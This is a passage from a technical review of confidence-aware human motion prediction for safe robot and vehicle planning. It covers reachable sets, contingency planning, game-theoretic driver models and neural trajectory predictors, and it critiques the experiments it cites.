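|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 105° left to 105° right |
| 1 | 88% | 120° left to 60° right |
| 2 | 98.2% | 120° left to 45° right |
| 3 | 99.8% | 120° left to 30° right |

The allowed headings shift towards the left-hand goal but stay broad. Walking directly to the right-hand goal remains possible until the third step.

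Trying every sequence of headings would be far too slow. Bansal and colleagues instead use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method behind the tracking error bound, which treats all histories that lead to the same position and belief as one. They define a function V over the joint states that starts out negative in a small region around the present state and positive everywhere else. V then changes over the forecast time τ according to

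∂V/∂τ + max over u in U(z) of ∇V · f(z, u) = 0,

where f(z, u) is the rate at which action u changes the position and the belief. In words, the robot finds the allowed action that would carry the person outwards fastest from each point on the region's boundary, and moves the boundary outwards at that speed. After time τ, the reachable joint states are those where V is zero or negative. The robot then drops the belief and keeps every position that appears with any belief at all. This gives the restricted reachable set, which the planner has to avoid.

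The equation needs a belief that changes continuously, although a real one jumps whenever an observation arrives. Bansal and colleagues use

db/dτ = γ(b₊ − b) + k(b),

where b₊ is the belief after a Bayesian update, γ is the number of observations per second, and k describes how people change their minds. Bajcsy derives this by averaging over the cases in which an observation does or does not arrive during a very short interval. The belief in the forecast is therefore a smoothed version of the one the robot will really hold.

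### A goal between two listed ones

The method was partly a response to the simulated collision described earlier, in which the person walked to an unlisted goal midway between two listed ones. To see what went wrong, suppose the person is walking to a desk 2 m straight ahead, and the two listed goals are 2 m to the left and right of the desk.

For a single step, the model gives walking straight ahead a probability of 8.1%, slightly more than the 7.5% for walking directly towards either listed goal. Over many steps, a Bayesian forecast makes the same walk very unlikely, because each imagined person keeps one goal and the random deviations from it largely cancel out. Bajcsy's two-second forecasts have 18 steps and a walking speed of 0.6 m/s. With those figures, imagined people heading for the left-hand goal end up about 62 cm left of the centre line on average, with a standard deviation of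 about 14 cm. Those heading for the other goal end up equally far to the right. The real person, on the centre line, is more than four standard deviations from the average position of either group.

The restricted reachable set has no such gap. Straight ahead is a likely heading at the first step, and it remains likely at the next because walking that way doesn't favour either goal. At δ = 2%, this heading drops out only in about the last 8 cm before the desk, when the listed goals are almost level with the person. In the simulation, the robot using this forecast passed the person safely.

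Bansal and colleagues repeated the scenario with a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, and a human participant. A motion-capture system measured the person's position 200 times a second. The robot had to reach a point behind the person's starting position, so the two approached each other. It kept replanning the next six seconds of its path. With the full forward reachable set, it had to leave the test area. With the Bayesian forecast, it planned a path through the space the person was about to enter, which Bajcsy says ended in a collision. With the restricted set, it corrected its course early and reached its goal without a collision.

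The TurtleBot test shows that the method works on a real robot with a real person, but the chosen scenario suits the method particularly well. The paper does not report how many runs were made.

### How δ changes the forecast

At δ = 0, every action is allowed and the restricted set equals the full forward reachable set. Raising δ removes headings, starting with those furthest from any listed goal. With equal belief in the two goals at 45 degrees, the thresholds work out as follows:

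| δ | Headings allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | All |
| 2% | Up to 105° on either side |
| 5% | Up to 75° on either side |
| 7% | Up to 45° on either side |
| 8% | Up to 15° on either side |
| 9% | None |

Raising δ moderately tightens the forecast without much harm. At 5%, however, walking straight to the desk no longer counts as a likely action once the person is about halfway there. At 8%, the robot no longer allows for someone walking directly to a goal on its list, because two bell curves overlap and make a direction between their peaks the most probable. Bansal and colleagues warn that too high a δ can make the reachable set overly optimistic.

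The right δ also depends on the list of actions. If 24 headings are equally likely, each has a probability of 4.2%, so a threshold of 2% would keep them all. If the 96 actions that Lu and colleagues use are equally likely, each has a probability of about 1%, and the same threshold would rule them all out. Bansal and colleagues use a continuous range of headings, so their δ is a probability per radian. Spreading the probability evenly over all headings gives 0.16 per radian. In their example, when δ is 0.2, the reachable set still contains the places straight ahead of the person.

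A lower threshold δ makes the robot's prior matter less. If δ is low enough, the robot allows for actions that suit either goal even if it strongly favours one, so a wrong prior does little harm.

### When the set is sure to contain the person

Bansal and colleagues give a condition for this. If g* is the person's real goal, whether or not it is listed, they require that

P(u | x; g*) ≥ δ implies P(u | x, b) ≥ δ, for every action u.

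The restricted set contains every place the person can reach through actions that are likely for their real goal, as long as all of those actions are also likely under the robot's belief. The robot doesn't need to know the goal or get the probabilities right.

The desk between the listed goals meets the condition at the start of the walk. At δ = 2%, someone going there might take any heading up to 75 degrees to either side, and the robot allows for headings up to 105 degrees. But a listed goal can still fail the condition. Someone going to the listed left-hand goal turns 120 degrees to the left in 3.3% of steps, but under an even belief that heading has a probability of only 1.7%, so the robot rules it out. The belief also changes during the forecast, so strictly the condition has to hold at every later joint state.

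The condition fails by a wide margin when the person's goal is behind them. Turning round has a probability of 13% for someone with that goal, but 0.15% under the robot's belief. At δ = 2%, no allowed heading takes the person backwards at more than half of walking speed, so someone who turns round and walks away is soon outside the reachable set. A step straight back is equally improbable for both of the goals the robot considers, so observing it leaves the robot's belief evenly split between them, and the next forecast excludes the same movement.

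Estimating model confidence would help here. If the robot also gave a 10% probability to the person's headings being random (β = 0), one step straight back by the person would raise that probability to about 76%. Every heading would then have a probability above 2%, so the restricted set would grow to the full forward reachable set. The two methods complement each other, since a low β alone forecasts only random steps, which cover too little ground for a steady walker. Bajcsy leaves this combination to future work.

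### Wider tests and the cost of computing the set

Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2021) developed the method further in *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction*, and Bajcsy's thesis describes the experiments. They simulated people who were more or less erratic than the model assumed, and people who walked to one of seven goals or around one of seven obstacles that the model did not include. At each moment they checked whether the person's whole path over the forecast horizon lay inside the predicted region, a strict form of coverage. They also measured how much of the full forward reachable set the region filled. Both forecasts assumed two goals, and δ was 0.02.

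In the tests with erratic people, the restricted set's coverage stayed high at every level of randomness, and the set filled about 45% of the full forward reachable set. The Bayesian region was about half the size of the restricted set, but its coverage fell as the person's behaviour moved further from the model. The restricted set's coverage also stayed relatively high when the model left out goals or obstacles.

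In one example, a person walking to one of two listed goals had to go around an obstacle, and the robot wrongly inferred that they were heading for the other. The Bayesian forecast shifted almost entirely towards that wrong goal, but the restricted set still contained the person's actual path.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from sorting actions and how much from drawing a larger region. The Bayesian forecast would also contain more paths if its probability threshold were lowered until its region doubled to the same size, and that version would have been a useful third forecast to test. The restricted set is also still large. At 45% of the full set, it would cover about 26 m² in a three-second forecast for someone walking at 1.42 m/s, or half of the room where Lu and colleagues ran their trial.

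Adding goals greatly increases the computation. With two goals, the joint state has three dimensions, two for position and one for the belief. Each further goal adds a dimension, which multiplies the number of grid points. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) puts the practical limit for grid methods at seven dimensions, which would allow six goals. The 21 goals in the trial by Lu and colleagues would need 22 dimensions.

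Bajcsy reports that the restricted set has a computational advantage when people can change goals. Its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast, while the Bayesian forecast became too slow beyond 1.8 seconds. But this comparison is a little unfair because that Bayesian forecast went through every possible sequence of goals. Carrying forward one probability for each pair of position and goal would give the same result with far less computation.

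*Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) presents a faster way to compute reachable sets when the robot's model of how another vehicle responds to steering and acceleration is uncertain. The method computes the reachable set for just one possible version of the vehicle, chosen because it can get almost as far towards the robot as any other. This took 0.154 seconds, compared with 0.457 seconds for the complete calculation covering every version, and the set reached at most 4.8% less far in the chosen direction.

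The saving disappears if the planner needs more than two directions. Das and Ornik also say that their set does not enclose all of the vehicle's possible movements, and it can be much too small in other directions. Their method handles uncertainty about the vehicle's mechanics rather than its destination, so it would speed up only part of the problem that Bansal and colleagues address.

### How long it takes to recognise a goal

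A robot can take a shorter path once it has inferred where the person is going, so its planner needs an estimate of how long this inference will take. Because the joint state includes the robot's belief, the learning rule can be treated as a dynamical system with the person's actions as inputs. The robot can then calculate when the belief could reach a target, such as 90% probability on the person's real goal.

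In the best case, the person's actions reveal their goal as clearly as possible, and in the worst case their actions are as ambiguous as possible. Both cases normally include only actions that are likely given the person's real goal. Without that limit, a person could hide the goal indefinitely by never walking towards it.

In the 2019 example described earlier, a robot is 90% sure that a person is moving randomly and has to recognise that they are walking nearly straight, with a standard deviation in heading of about 6 degrees. The robot recognises the walk in 3.2 seconds at the fastest, when the person walks exactly straight, and in 11.2 seconds at the slowest, when the person always walks slightly to one side, at the least likely angle that δ still allows.

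Bansal and colleagues state that angle as 15 degrees, but their formula gives about 13. At 15 degrees, random movement would be the better explanation, and the robot would never become sure. With separate observations, reaching 90% under Bayes' rule takes two exactly straight headings or seven headings at 13 degrees.

Bajcsy and colleagues used the same approach in their 2021 study of models that adapt online. In one of several indoor navigation examples, they examined how long a robot takes to detect that its model is wrong. A person walks at 0.6 m/s in a simulated bookstore, and the robot assumes they are going to the door. The robot considers only β = 0 and β = 1, which it initially treats as equally likely. Even if the person's actions are as informative as possible, the robot needs 0.9 to 2.72 seconds to reach 90% belief in β = 0, depending on where the person starts. In that time, the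 robot makes two to six observations and the person walks 0.5 to 1.6 m.

These are best-case times, so no behaviour would let the robot notice sooner. It notices quickly in the open space near the door, where someone can walk away from the door. In a cramped corner it takes longer, because the few moves that avoid the shelves could lead either to the door or somewhere else. It also takes longer if the robot starts out confident in its model. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that robots should be more cautious around people in confined spaces, and recommend replanning at intervals shorter than the best-case time so the robot can react as soon as its belief changes.

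In a simulated living room with two listed goals, they compared the direct route to each goal with the most and least revealing routes. For one goal, the direct route was already as revealing as possible and took 1.03 seconds to bring the belief to 90%, while the least revealing route took 5.13 seconds. For the other goal, the most revealing route took 1.03 seconds, the direct route 2.05 seconds and the least revealing route 3.08 seconds. The most revealing routes turn early towards the side where the goal lies, while the least revealing routes zigzag.

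The approach also works for a robot that keeps a single estimate instead of a belief. In the bookstore example, the robot learns how much a person cares about avoiding obstacles compared with getting to a goal quickly. If it started by assuming that the person mostly wanted to avoid obstacles, it needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn the opposite, because the shelves force everyone to take detours at first. If it started with an estimate of 25% for obstacle avoidance, it could reach any other value in under 2.2 seconds. A designer can therefore choose an initial guess that is easy to correct, which may be more useful than trying to make an accurate one.

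### Plans that branch once the goal is clear

Contingency planning makes direct use of these times. The robot plans one path up to a branching time, which has to be safe for every listed goal, and a separate continuation for each goal after that. It chooses the combination that minimises

cost of the shared path + Σ b(g) × (cost of the continuation for g).

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) contrasts this with reactive planning, where a vehicle changes course only after detecting what the other driver is doing. A vehicle with a branching plan has a response ready for each outcome before it knows which one will occur. The paper calls these outcomes "known unknowns" because the designer has to list them in advance.

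The branching time is critical. If it comes too early, the robot has to choose a continuation while it is still unsure, and may already be in a position from which no plan is safe for both goals. In the left-turn simulation described earlier, Bajcsy and colleagues set it to the worst-case time to learn. They modelled the oncoming driver as travelling at 6 m/s and either going straight on or steering hard to one side, with an observation every 0.09 seconds. They calculated the worst case for each manoeuvre and used the longer of the two times. (The 2019 paper prints the shorter one, apparently by mistake, since a plan that branches then would be unsafe for the other goal.)

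Waiting for the worst-case time kept the cars apart even with a wrong prior, unlike branching after a guessed 0.33 seconds. It also cost surprisingly little progress:

| Plan | Distance left to the goal, correct prior | Even prior | Wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches after 0.33 s | 5.13 m | 6.10 m | 5.13 m |
| Branches after the worst-case time | 2.33 m | 3.42 m | 5.25 m |
| Never branches | 6.88 m | 6.88 m | 6.88 m |

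When the prior was either correct or even, the car that waited longer got closer to its goal, perhaps because the other car often committed to a path that it then had to abandon. The two figures of 5.13 m also have identical standard deviations, so one may be a copying error.

The actual time can exceed the worst-case time, even if the driver has one of the two listed goals. The calculation includes only actions with a probability of at least 27% given the real manoeuvre, but a driver who follows the noisy-rational model will sometimes take a less likely action. If that happens at the wrong moment, the robot may still be unsure when it has to branch.

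*RACP* (2024), which proposes a contingency planner that also weighs risk, criticises the approach for the opposite reason. Planning for the most ambiguous behaviour gives the latest possible branching time, so the robot is often more cautious than it needs to be. The calculation also becomes impractical with several other vehicles. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) proposes plans with several branching times, because the intentions of different road users usually become clear at different times. A single branching time either comes before some of those intentions are clear or wastes what the robot has already learned about the other road users.

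The branching time can also determine what kind of planner the robot has. Peters et al. (2023) show in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* that if the branching time equals the planning horizon, the plan never branches, and the robot looks for a single path that suits every intention.

A robot doesn't have to fix the time in advance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it could treat an outcome as settled once its probability passes some level, such as 95%, although this is safe only if the probabilities are reliable. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calculates the robot's best response for every combination of positions and beliefs about the person. The robot guards against every type of person to which it gives a probability of at least 20%. If the probability of a discarded type rises back to that level, the robot guards against that type again, and the calculation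 allows for this in advance.

They tested it in simulation with a car approaching someone who is crossing the road, either on foot or on a much faster Segway. The safety guarantee assumes that the person never acts in a way that only a discarded type would. In a second set of trials they broke this assumption by letting the person act like types with a probability as low as 5%. Each figure comes from 1,000 trials:

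| Planner | Failures, assumption holds | Failures, assumption broken | Average time, assumption holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the likeliest type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.49 s |
| Contingency planner | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.20 s |
| Guards against both types throughout | 0% | 0% | 6.27 s |
| Hu and colleagues | 0% | 3.3% | 4.73 s |

Their planner is the best choice while the assumption holds, since it has no failures and is almost as fast as the planner that relies on the most likely type. When the assumption fails, it is hardly safer than the contingency planner.

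Hu later measured how often this happens with an opponent trained to confuse the robot. In 475 of 20,000 simulated encounters, the opponent did something the robot had ruled out, and 338 of those (71%) ended with a collision or the car off the road. Of the other 19,525 encounters, 100 ended the same way. Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting conditions when the robot's inference would fail, and tested only encounters that the classifier accepted. The number that ended in a collision or off the road dropped from 438 to 107 in 20,000, and in 101 of those the robot had again ruled out what the opponent did.

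## People who react to the robot

Fisac and colleagues assume that people ignore the quadcopter, so their forecast of a person's path is the same whatever the robot does. Most people react to a robot, as Lu and colleagues saw in their room trial. If a robot's model leaves this out, the robot may treat a person politely moving out of its way as a sign that the model is wrong.

Suppose a person is walking to a goal 10 m ahead, sees the robot coming the other way and steps 1 m to the left to let it pass. As in the earlier example with four headings, this sidestep almost rules out β = 10. The robot now puts the probability that the person steps straight back into its way at about 23%, compared with under 0.01% if it had stayed confident. With a 1% threshold, it cannot use the gap the person just made for it.

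A person who stops to let the robot pass causes a different mistake. As described earlier, a pause raises the robot's confidence under the quadcopter's Q, so the robot keeps predicting that the person will set off again, and both end up waiting for each other.

### The freezing problem

A robot that plans as if nobody in a crowd will make room for it can fail to find a path. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

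Other researchers had tried to prevent freezing by narrowing the forecast for each person. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains why this is not enough. Even if a robot knows everyone's future path exactly, treating those paths as fixed limits it to the gaps they leave. Each additional person leaves less free floor, so the best route gets steadily worse. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor in a perfect forecast, even if they would let someone through. In one cafeteria run, a robot that did not expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to get out of their way.

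Estimating β cannot solve this problem, because even the narrowest correct forecast may leave no gap for the robot. A falling β makes the robot freeze sooner. In the trial by Lu and colleagues, the five people had about 10 m² each, and the forecasts already filled most of the free space. Trautman's cafeteria could be much more crowded, with up to about one person per square metre.

People get through such crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman builds this into the forecast by predicting everyone's path together, including the robot's:

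P(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × Π P(path of i | movements of i so far),

where the product runs over the robot and every person. The factor ψ is small if any two paths come close together at the same moment, so the most probable combinations are those in which everybody gives way a little. The robot then follows its own path from the most probable combination.

Trautman compared several planners over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. At close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control.

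It is risky for a robot to expect cooperation from someone who hasn't seen it or doesn't want to give way. Trautman argues that as the robot gets closer to the person, the evidence from their movements outweighs the assumption that they will cooperate, and the robot goes around them. This correction may come late, and the method doesn't separately measure how well the cooperative model fits.

### Leaders and followers

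Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, added a confidence measure to a model of people who react. In their examples, a robot car merges into a roundabout or changes lanes near a human-driven car. They model the encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses a course of action and a follower chooses the best response to it. The human driver may be the leader or the follower.

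The model is the noisy-rational one, with two changes. It assigns probabilities to whole manoeuvres lasting two seconds instead of single steps, and a reward R replaces Q. R adds up how well a manoeuvre serves the driver's wishes to travel near the speed limit, drive smoothly, keep to the lane, make progress and avoid a collision. If u_H is the driver's manoeuvre and u_R the robot's, then

follower: P(u_H | x, u_R; β) ∝ exp(β R(x, u_H, u_R))

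leader: P(u_H | x; β) ∝ exp(β R(x, u_H, u_R*)),

where u_R* is the robot's best response to u_H. A follower takes the robot's plan as given, while a leader counts on the robot to adapt.

The robot keeps a joint belief about the role and β, just as the quadcopter can for the goal and β. Tian and colleagues use β values of 0.1, 1 and 20, which gives six pairs. Suppose the robot is merging and the driver can slow down, keep going or swerve. Say that these score −1, −3 and −5 for a follower, and −1, 0 and −5 for a leader, who expects the robot to brake. Starting from equal belief in the six pairs, one observation has this effect:

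| Driver's action | Follower | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 78% | 26% | 39% | 35% |
| Keeps going | 17% | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Swerves | 54% | 96% | 4% | practically 0 |

Whether the driver slows down or keeps going, the robot becomes slightly more confident, because each action makes sense in one of the roles. Only the swerve, which makes sense in neither, shifts the belief to the lowest β. If the robot had considered only leaders, a driver who slowed down would have reduced the belief in β = 20 to almost zero, as the pedestrian did by stepping aside.

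### The backward reachable tube

Tian and colleagues use this belief in a safety monitor, a separate program that lets the planner control the robot until a collision becomes possible and then takes over. The monitor uses a backward reachable tube, the set of all joint states of robot and person from which the robot is not guaranteed to avoid a collision within a given time, here two seconds.

Suppose the robot car is following another car, both at 10 m/s, and the robot can brake at 5 m/s². If the car in front can brake at 8 m/s², it stops after 6.25 m and the robot after 10 m, so any gap under 3.75 m is inside the tube. If the robot can rule out the front car braking harder than 6 m/s², the limit falls to about 1.7 m. Unlike a forward reachable set, the tube accounts for how the robot can react, so it usually restricts the robot less.

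To compute the tube, let ℓ(x) be a function that is zero or negative when the two cars collide and positive otherwise. Tian and colleagues start from V = ℓ and work backwards in time by solving

min{∂V/∂τ + max over u_R, min over u_H of ∇V · f(x, u_H, u_R), ℓ(x) − V} = 0,

where f gives the rate at which the joint state changes, and u_R and u_H are now the controls at a single moment. The robot picks the controls that raise V the most and the driver picks those that lower it the most, as if trying to cause a crash. The term ℓ − V prevents V from rising above ℓ, so a state that leads to a collision remains unsafe even if the cars would separate afterwards. The tube consists of all the states where V is zero or negative.

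In the traditional version, the driver can use every control the car allows. Tian and colleagues restrict the driver as follows:

1. Average the probability of each manoeuvre over the belief about the role and β.
2. Discard manoeuvres with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. Find the highest and lowest acceleration and turning rate that occur at any moment of the remaining manoeuvres.
4. Look up the tube for those limits in a set computed in advance.

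If the robot is confident that the driver is a follower, few manoeuvres pass the probability threshold and the tube is small. As β falls, the probabilities even out, more manoeuvres pass, and the tube grows back towards the worst case.

As with the likely-action set, the right threshold depends on how many manoeuvres are on the list. If there were more than 1,000 equally likely manoeuvres, the robot would discard them all instead of returning to the worst case. Tian and colleagues generate the list from simple curves of acceleration and steering, but do not give its length.

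The limits on a follower also assume that the robot carries out its plan. When the monitor takes over, the robot departs from that plan, and the driver may react in ways that the limits exclude. But the limits also allow more than the manoeuvres they are based on. If one likely manoeuvre involves hard braking and another a sharp turn, the robot guards against a driver who does both at once.

### Tests with simulated drivers

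Tian and colleagues compared their tube with the worst-case one for three types of simulated driver. "Modelled" drivers played the game rationally, "noisy" ones played it less well, and "unmodelled" ones held their controls constant, like someone who is distracted. Each test had 20 interactions. The table gives the percentage of time for which the safety controller overrode the planner (the paper defines this rate as a number of time steps but discusses it as a percentage):

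| Setting and driver | Worst-case tube | Tube with role and β | Gain in robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout, unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Highway, modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Highway, unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

There were no collisions with either tube. As Tian and colleagues intended, the new tube interfered much less than the worst-case tube when the driver played the game, and hardly less when the driver did not. The planner always assumed that the driver was a follower, which was sometimes wrong, so the monitor also had to work when the planner was wrong.

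The absence of collisions is weaker evidence than the drop in overrides. Each row covers 20 interactions, so its true collision rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Holding the controls constant is also a fairly easy misfit to detect, because it begins at once and never stops. A harder test would be a driver who starts to give way and then changes their mind. The belief update has no smoothing, so evidence that the driver was cooperating does not fade. Each update also uses the last two seconds of driving. If the robot updates more often than every two seconds, it counts the same movement more than once, which can create false confidence.

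Two further roundabout tests each removed one part of the method. Without β, the robot still inferred the driver's role but always relied on the game. It collided with unmodelled drivers in 25% of interactions, and its safety controller was active only 11.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the full method. The tube was too small because the limits on the driver's controls excluded what the driver was actually doing.

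The other version kept β but, like the quadcopter's model, assumed that people ignore the robot. With modelled drivers, it had no collisions but spent 24.7% of the time under override, about the same as the worst-case tube's 23.3%, so estimating β in a model without reactions gained nothing over assuming the worst for these drivers. Confidence was always low because the drivers kept reacting to the robot. This is the clearest evidence that a robot can misread people's courtesy as a sign that its model is bad.

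The simulated drivers are the most favourable case for the full method, however, since they played the same game that the robot assumed.

### Recorded traffic

For a test with real drivers, Tian and colleagues used 200 two-car encounters from the INTERACTION dataset of recorded traffic. They treated one car as the robot and computed its tubes while replaying both cars' movements. These drivers had reacted to each other, unlike the people in the walks replayed for the quadcopter, so the recordings contain real cooperation.

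Tian and colleagues compared both tubes with a third, which they computed from the highest and lowest controls that the other driver used in the following two seconds. A robot couldn't know these controls in advance, but they give the smallest tube that the method could safely produce. The tube with role and β was closer to this minimum than the worst-case tube, and fewer of the 200 encounters entered it. They present both differences in a chart and call them significant, but give no figures in the text.

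On average the new tube was still larger than the minimum, which the researchers take as a sign that it remains safe. But the average could hide moments when the tube was too small to rule out a collision. The replay also stopped as soon as the cars entered a tube, and the safety controller never drove, so the test measures how cautious the method is rather than whether it prevents crashes. The weights in the reward came from the same collection of recordings, which probably helped the model fit.

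Real drivers sometimes entered even the smallest tube. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the broad limits on the driver's controls and the assumption that the driver uses those controls to cause a crash. A robot with this monitor would therefore brake or swerve in situations that human drivers handle routinely.

### Unknown preferences and more than two cars

The method assumes that every driver weighs speed, comfort and safety the same way. A driver with other priorities seems to fit neither role, so the robot becomes cautious even if that driver is quite predictable. A robot can instead infer the other driver's intent during the encounter. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) uses a full probability distribution over that intent. In tests at an intersection, this kept the robot further from an aggressive opponent than using only the most probable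 intent did. But like a belief about goals alone, the distribution cannot show that none of the intents fits, so the robot would still need something like β.

The tube also covers only two cars. Their joint state has five dimensions: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each car's speed. A third car would add four more, making nine, and Hu gives seven as the practical limit for grid methods. Computing a separate tube for each neighbouring car is possible, but a manoeuvre that avoids one car could take the robot into the tube of another.

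*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) solves a larger, 39-dimensional problem by training neural networks to approximate V and the best controls. In the simulation, a robot arm and a human arm reach for objects on the same table, neither knowing which object the other wants. A learned model predicts how the person will respond to the robot's plan, and the robot guards against the range of likely responses, much as in Tian and colleagues' method.

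| Controller | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety controller | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Guards against any movement | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predicts the person without the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| Predicts the person's response to the plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

Each row comes from 1,000 trials. Predicting the person's response cut the time by about a quarter, and the difference between 14 and 19 collisions could easily be due to chance. Pandya and colleagues do not estimate β. They assume the robot always gives at least a minimum probability to whatever the person does next, so the guarantee could fail if the person responds in a way unlike any in the model's training data.

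### Pedestrians who may not cooperate

Pedestrians have no lanes and can stop or turn at any moment, so their reactions are harder to model than those of drivers. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested how far people cooperate with a robot. The workspace was 3.5 m square, slightly smaller than the quadcopter's room. Eighty people, two at a time, carried blocks between tables while a robot moved among them at up to 0.3 m/s. The team used a small robot in Michigan and a much heavier one in Toulouse.

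The researchers measured how much the person and the robot each did to avoid a coming collision. A positive score means moving out of the way, and a negative score means moving closer to a collision. With the small robot, people scored −0.04 on average and the robot 0.03. With the large one, people scored 0.02 and the robot 0.18. The robots therefore did most of the avoiding, and people around the small one moved slightly closer to a collision on average.

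CoHAN, a planner that assumes people and the robot cooperate equally, had an average prediction error of 0.95 m in Toulouse and 1.51 m in Michigan. In Michigan, extending people's present velocity gave a smaller error of 1.15 m. Neither CoHAN nor a neural predictor that also modelled the robot's influence clearly improved the combined productivity of people and robot. Both did worse on that measure than a robot that ignored people, presumably because people walked around it. With a confidence estimate, the robot in Michigan could have stopped relying on cooperation, but none of the five versions in the study had one.

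*AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the robot adapt its model of the person. The model is a game in which the person predicts the robot's movements and chooses their own. After each step, the robot compares the predicted movements with the real ones and adjusts its estimates of each side's top speed and preferred distance. Ten people each went through a doorway 20 times with a real robot, without a collision. Some always went first after a few rounds, while others began to let the robot go ahead.

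Those 200 rounds are encouraging, but the robot knew where each person was going, and Liao and colleagues did not test any other predictor with real people in the doorway. Their method can learn that someone walks faster or comes closer than expected. If no value for speed or distance explains what the person is doing, the method adjusts those values anyway. The 2024 framework for vehicles and pedestrians mentioned earlier is closer to the method of Tian and colleagues, because it updates a rationality coefficient within a game.

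People also adapt to a robot's behavior. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, point out that if a vehicle always yields, pedestrians learn to push in front of it, and the vehicle may freeze. Their vehicle instead plays a repeated game of chicken. Whenever a collision is possible, it chooses at random between full and half speed. The probability of slowing down rises as the vehicle and pedestrian get closer, but never reaches 100%. A robot that backs away whenever its confidence falls could have the same problem as one that always yields, if people discover that moving erratically makes it back away.

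They tested the vehicle with 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. The chance of a pedestrian yielding rose as the collision point approached. The game fit this pattern well, but only if it treated a collision as being as bad for the pedestrian as a three-second delay. The vehicle's calculations used 100 seconds. The low figure may reflect the artificial conditions, since the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s and had a person on board who could stop it. People may also have been avoiding an uncomfortably close pass rather than an injury. In either case, a robot that used weights from this experiment on a real street would predict far bolder pedestrians than it would meet.

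More data on how pedestrians react to robots would help all of these models. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* presents a theory that lets the forecast depend on the robot's actions, but trains its predictor on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) recalculates the uncertainty in its forecasts for each plan the robot considers, but so far only in simulated crowds.

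## Confidence in neural predictors of driving

Many recent traffic predictors are neural networks. They have no goal set and no Q, so a robot cannot apply the noisy-rational formula to them directly. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, by Kensuke Nakamura and Somil Bansal, adapts β to such networks. Their example is Trajectron++, a leading predictor when it appeared in 2020. It uses the road map and the recent movements of a car and its neighbours to produce a bell curve for the driver's steering rate and acceleration at each moment of the next three seconds. Like other pattern-based predictors, it can assign high probability to wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations.

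### Stretching the bell curve

If μ is the predicted mean of the driver's controls and Σ is their covariance, which describes the spread around that mean, Nakamura and Bansal replace the forecast with

u ~ N(μ, Σ/β), where β lies between a chosen minimum β_low and 1.

At β = 1 the robot uses the network's forecast unchanged. At β = 0.03, the lowest value tested, the standard deviations are 5.8 times as large. Changing β does not move the centre of the forecast, even if the network's prediction is wrong.

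This is the noisy-rational model in another form. A bell curve is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, so dividing the covariance by β gives

P(u) ∝ exp(βQ), with Q = −d²/2.

The network's prediction replaces the goal, and controls close to it count as good actions. This gives β a natural unit, since β = 1 means that the network's predicted spread is right. But that spread may be unreliable. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) had to change how they trained several leading predictors to make the predictors' confidence estimates more reliable.

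The robot keeps a belief about only two values, β_low and 1, which start at 50% each. It updates them from each observed control with Bayes' rule and the same smoothing as before, then interpolates:

β = β_low × b(β_low) + 1 × b(1).

Interpolation lets β change smoothly, but it understates the robot's uncertainty. If the robot assigns equal probability to β values of 0.03 and 1, the interpolated β is 0.515. This widens the standard deviations by only 39%, although they should be 5.8 times as wide if the true value is 0.03. They double only when the probability of 0.03 reaches 77%.

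Moderate errors can also make the robot overconfident. If a driver's controls are always two standard deviations from the forecast, counting steering and acceleration together, the best-fitting β is 0.5, but the robot compares only 0.03 and 1. Each observation is about 4.8 times as likely under β = 1 as under β = 0.03, so the robot becomes more and more certain that the network is right.

### One network for every reachable set

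For steering and acceleration separately, the robot then keeps the part of the stretched bell curve that is centred on the prediction and contains a probability of γ, the truncation parameter. It discards the rest. A larger γ makes the robot more cautious. Nakamura and Bansal use γ = 0.075, so the range extends only 0.09 of the network's standard deviations to each side of the prediction at β = 1, and 0.54 at β = 0.03, the lowest confidence. Even the wider range excludes 59% of the original forecast's probability for each control.

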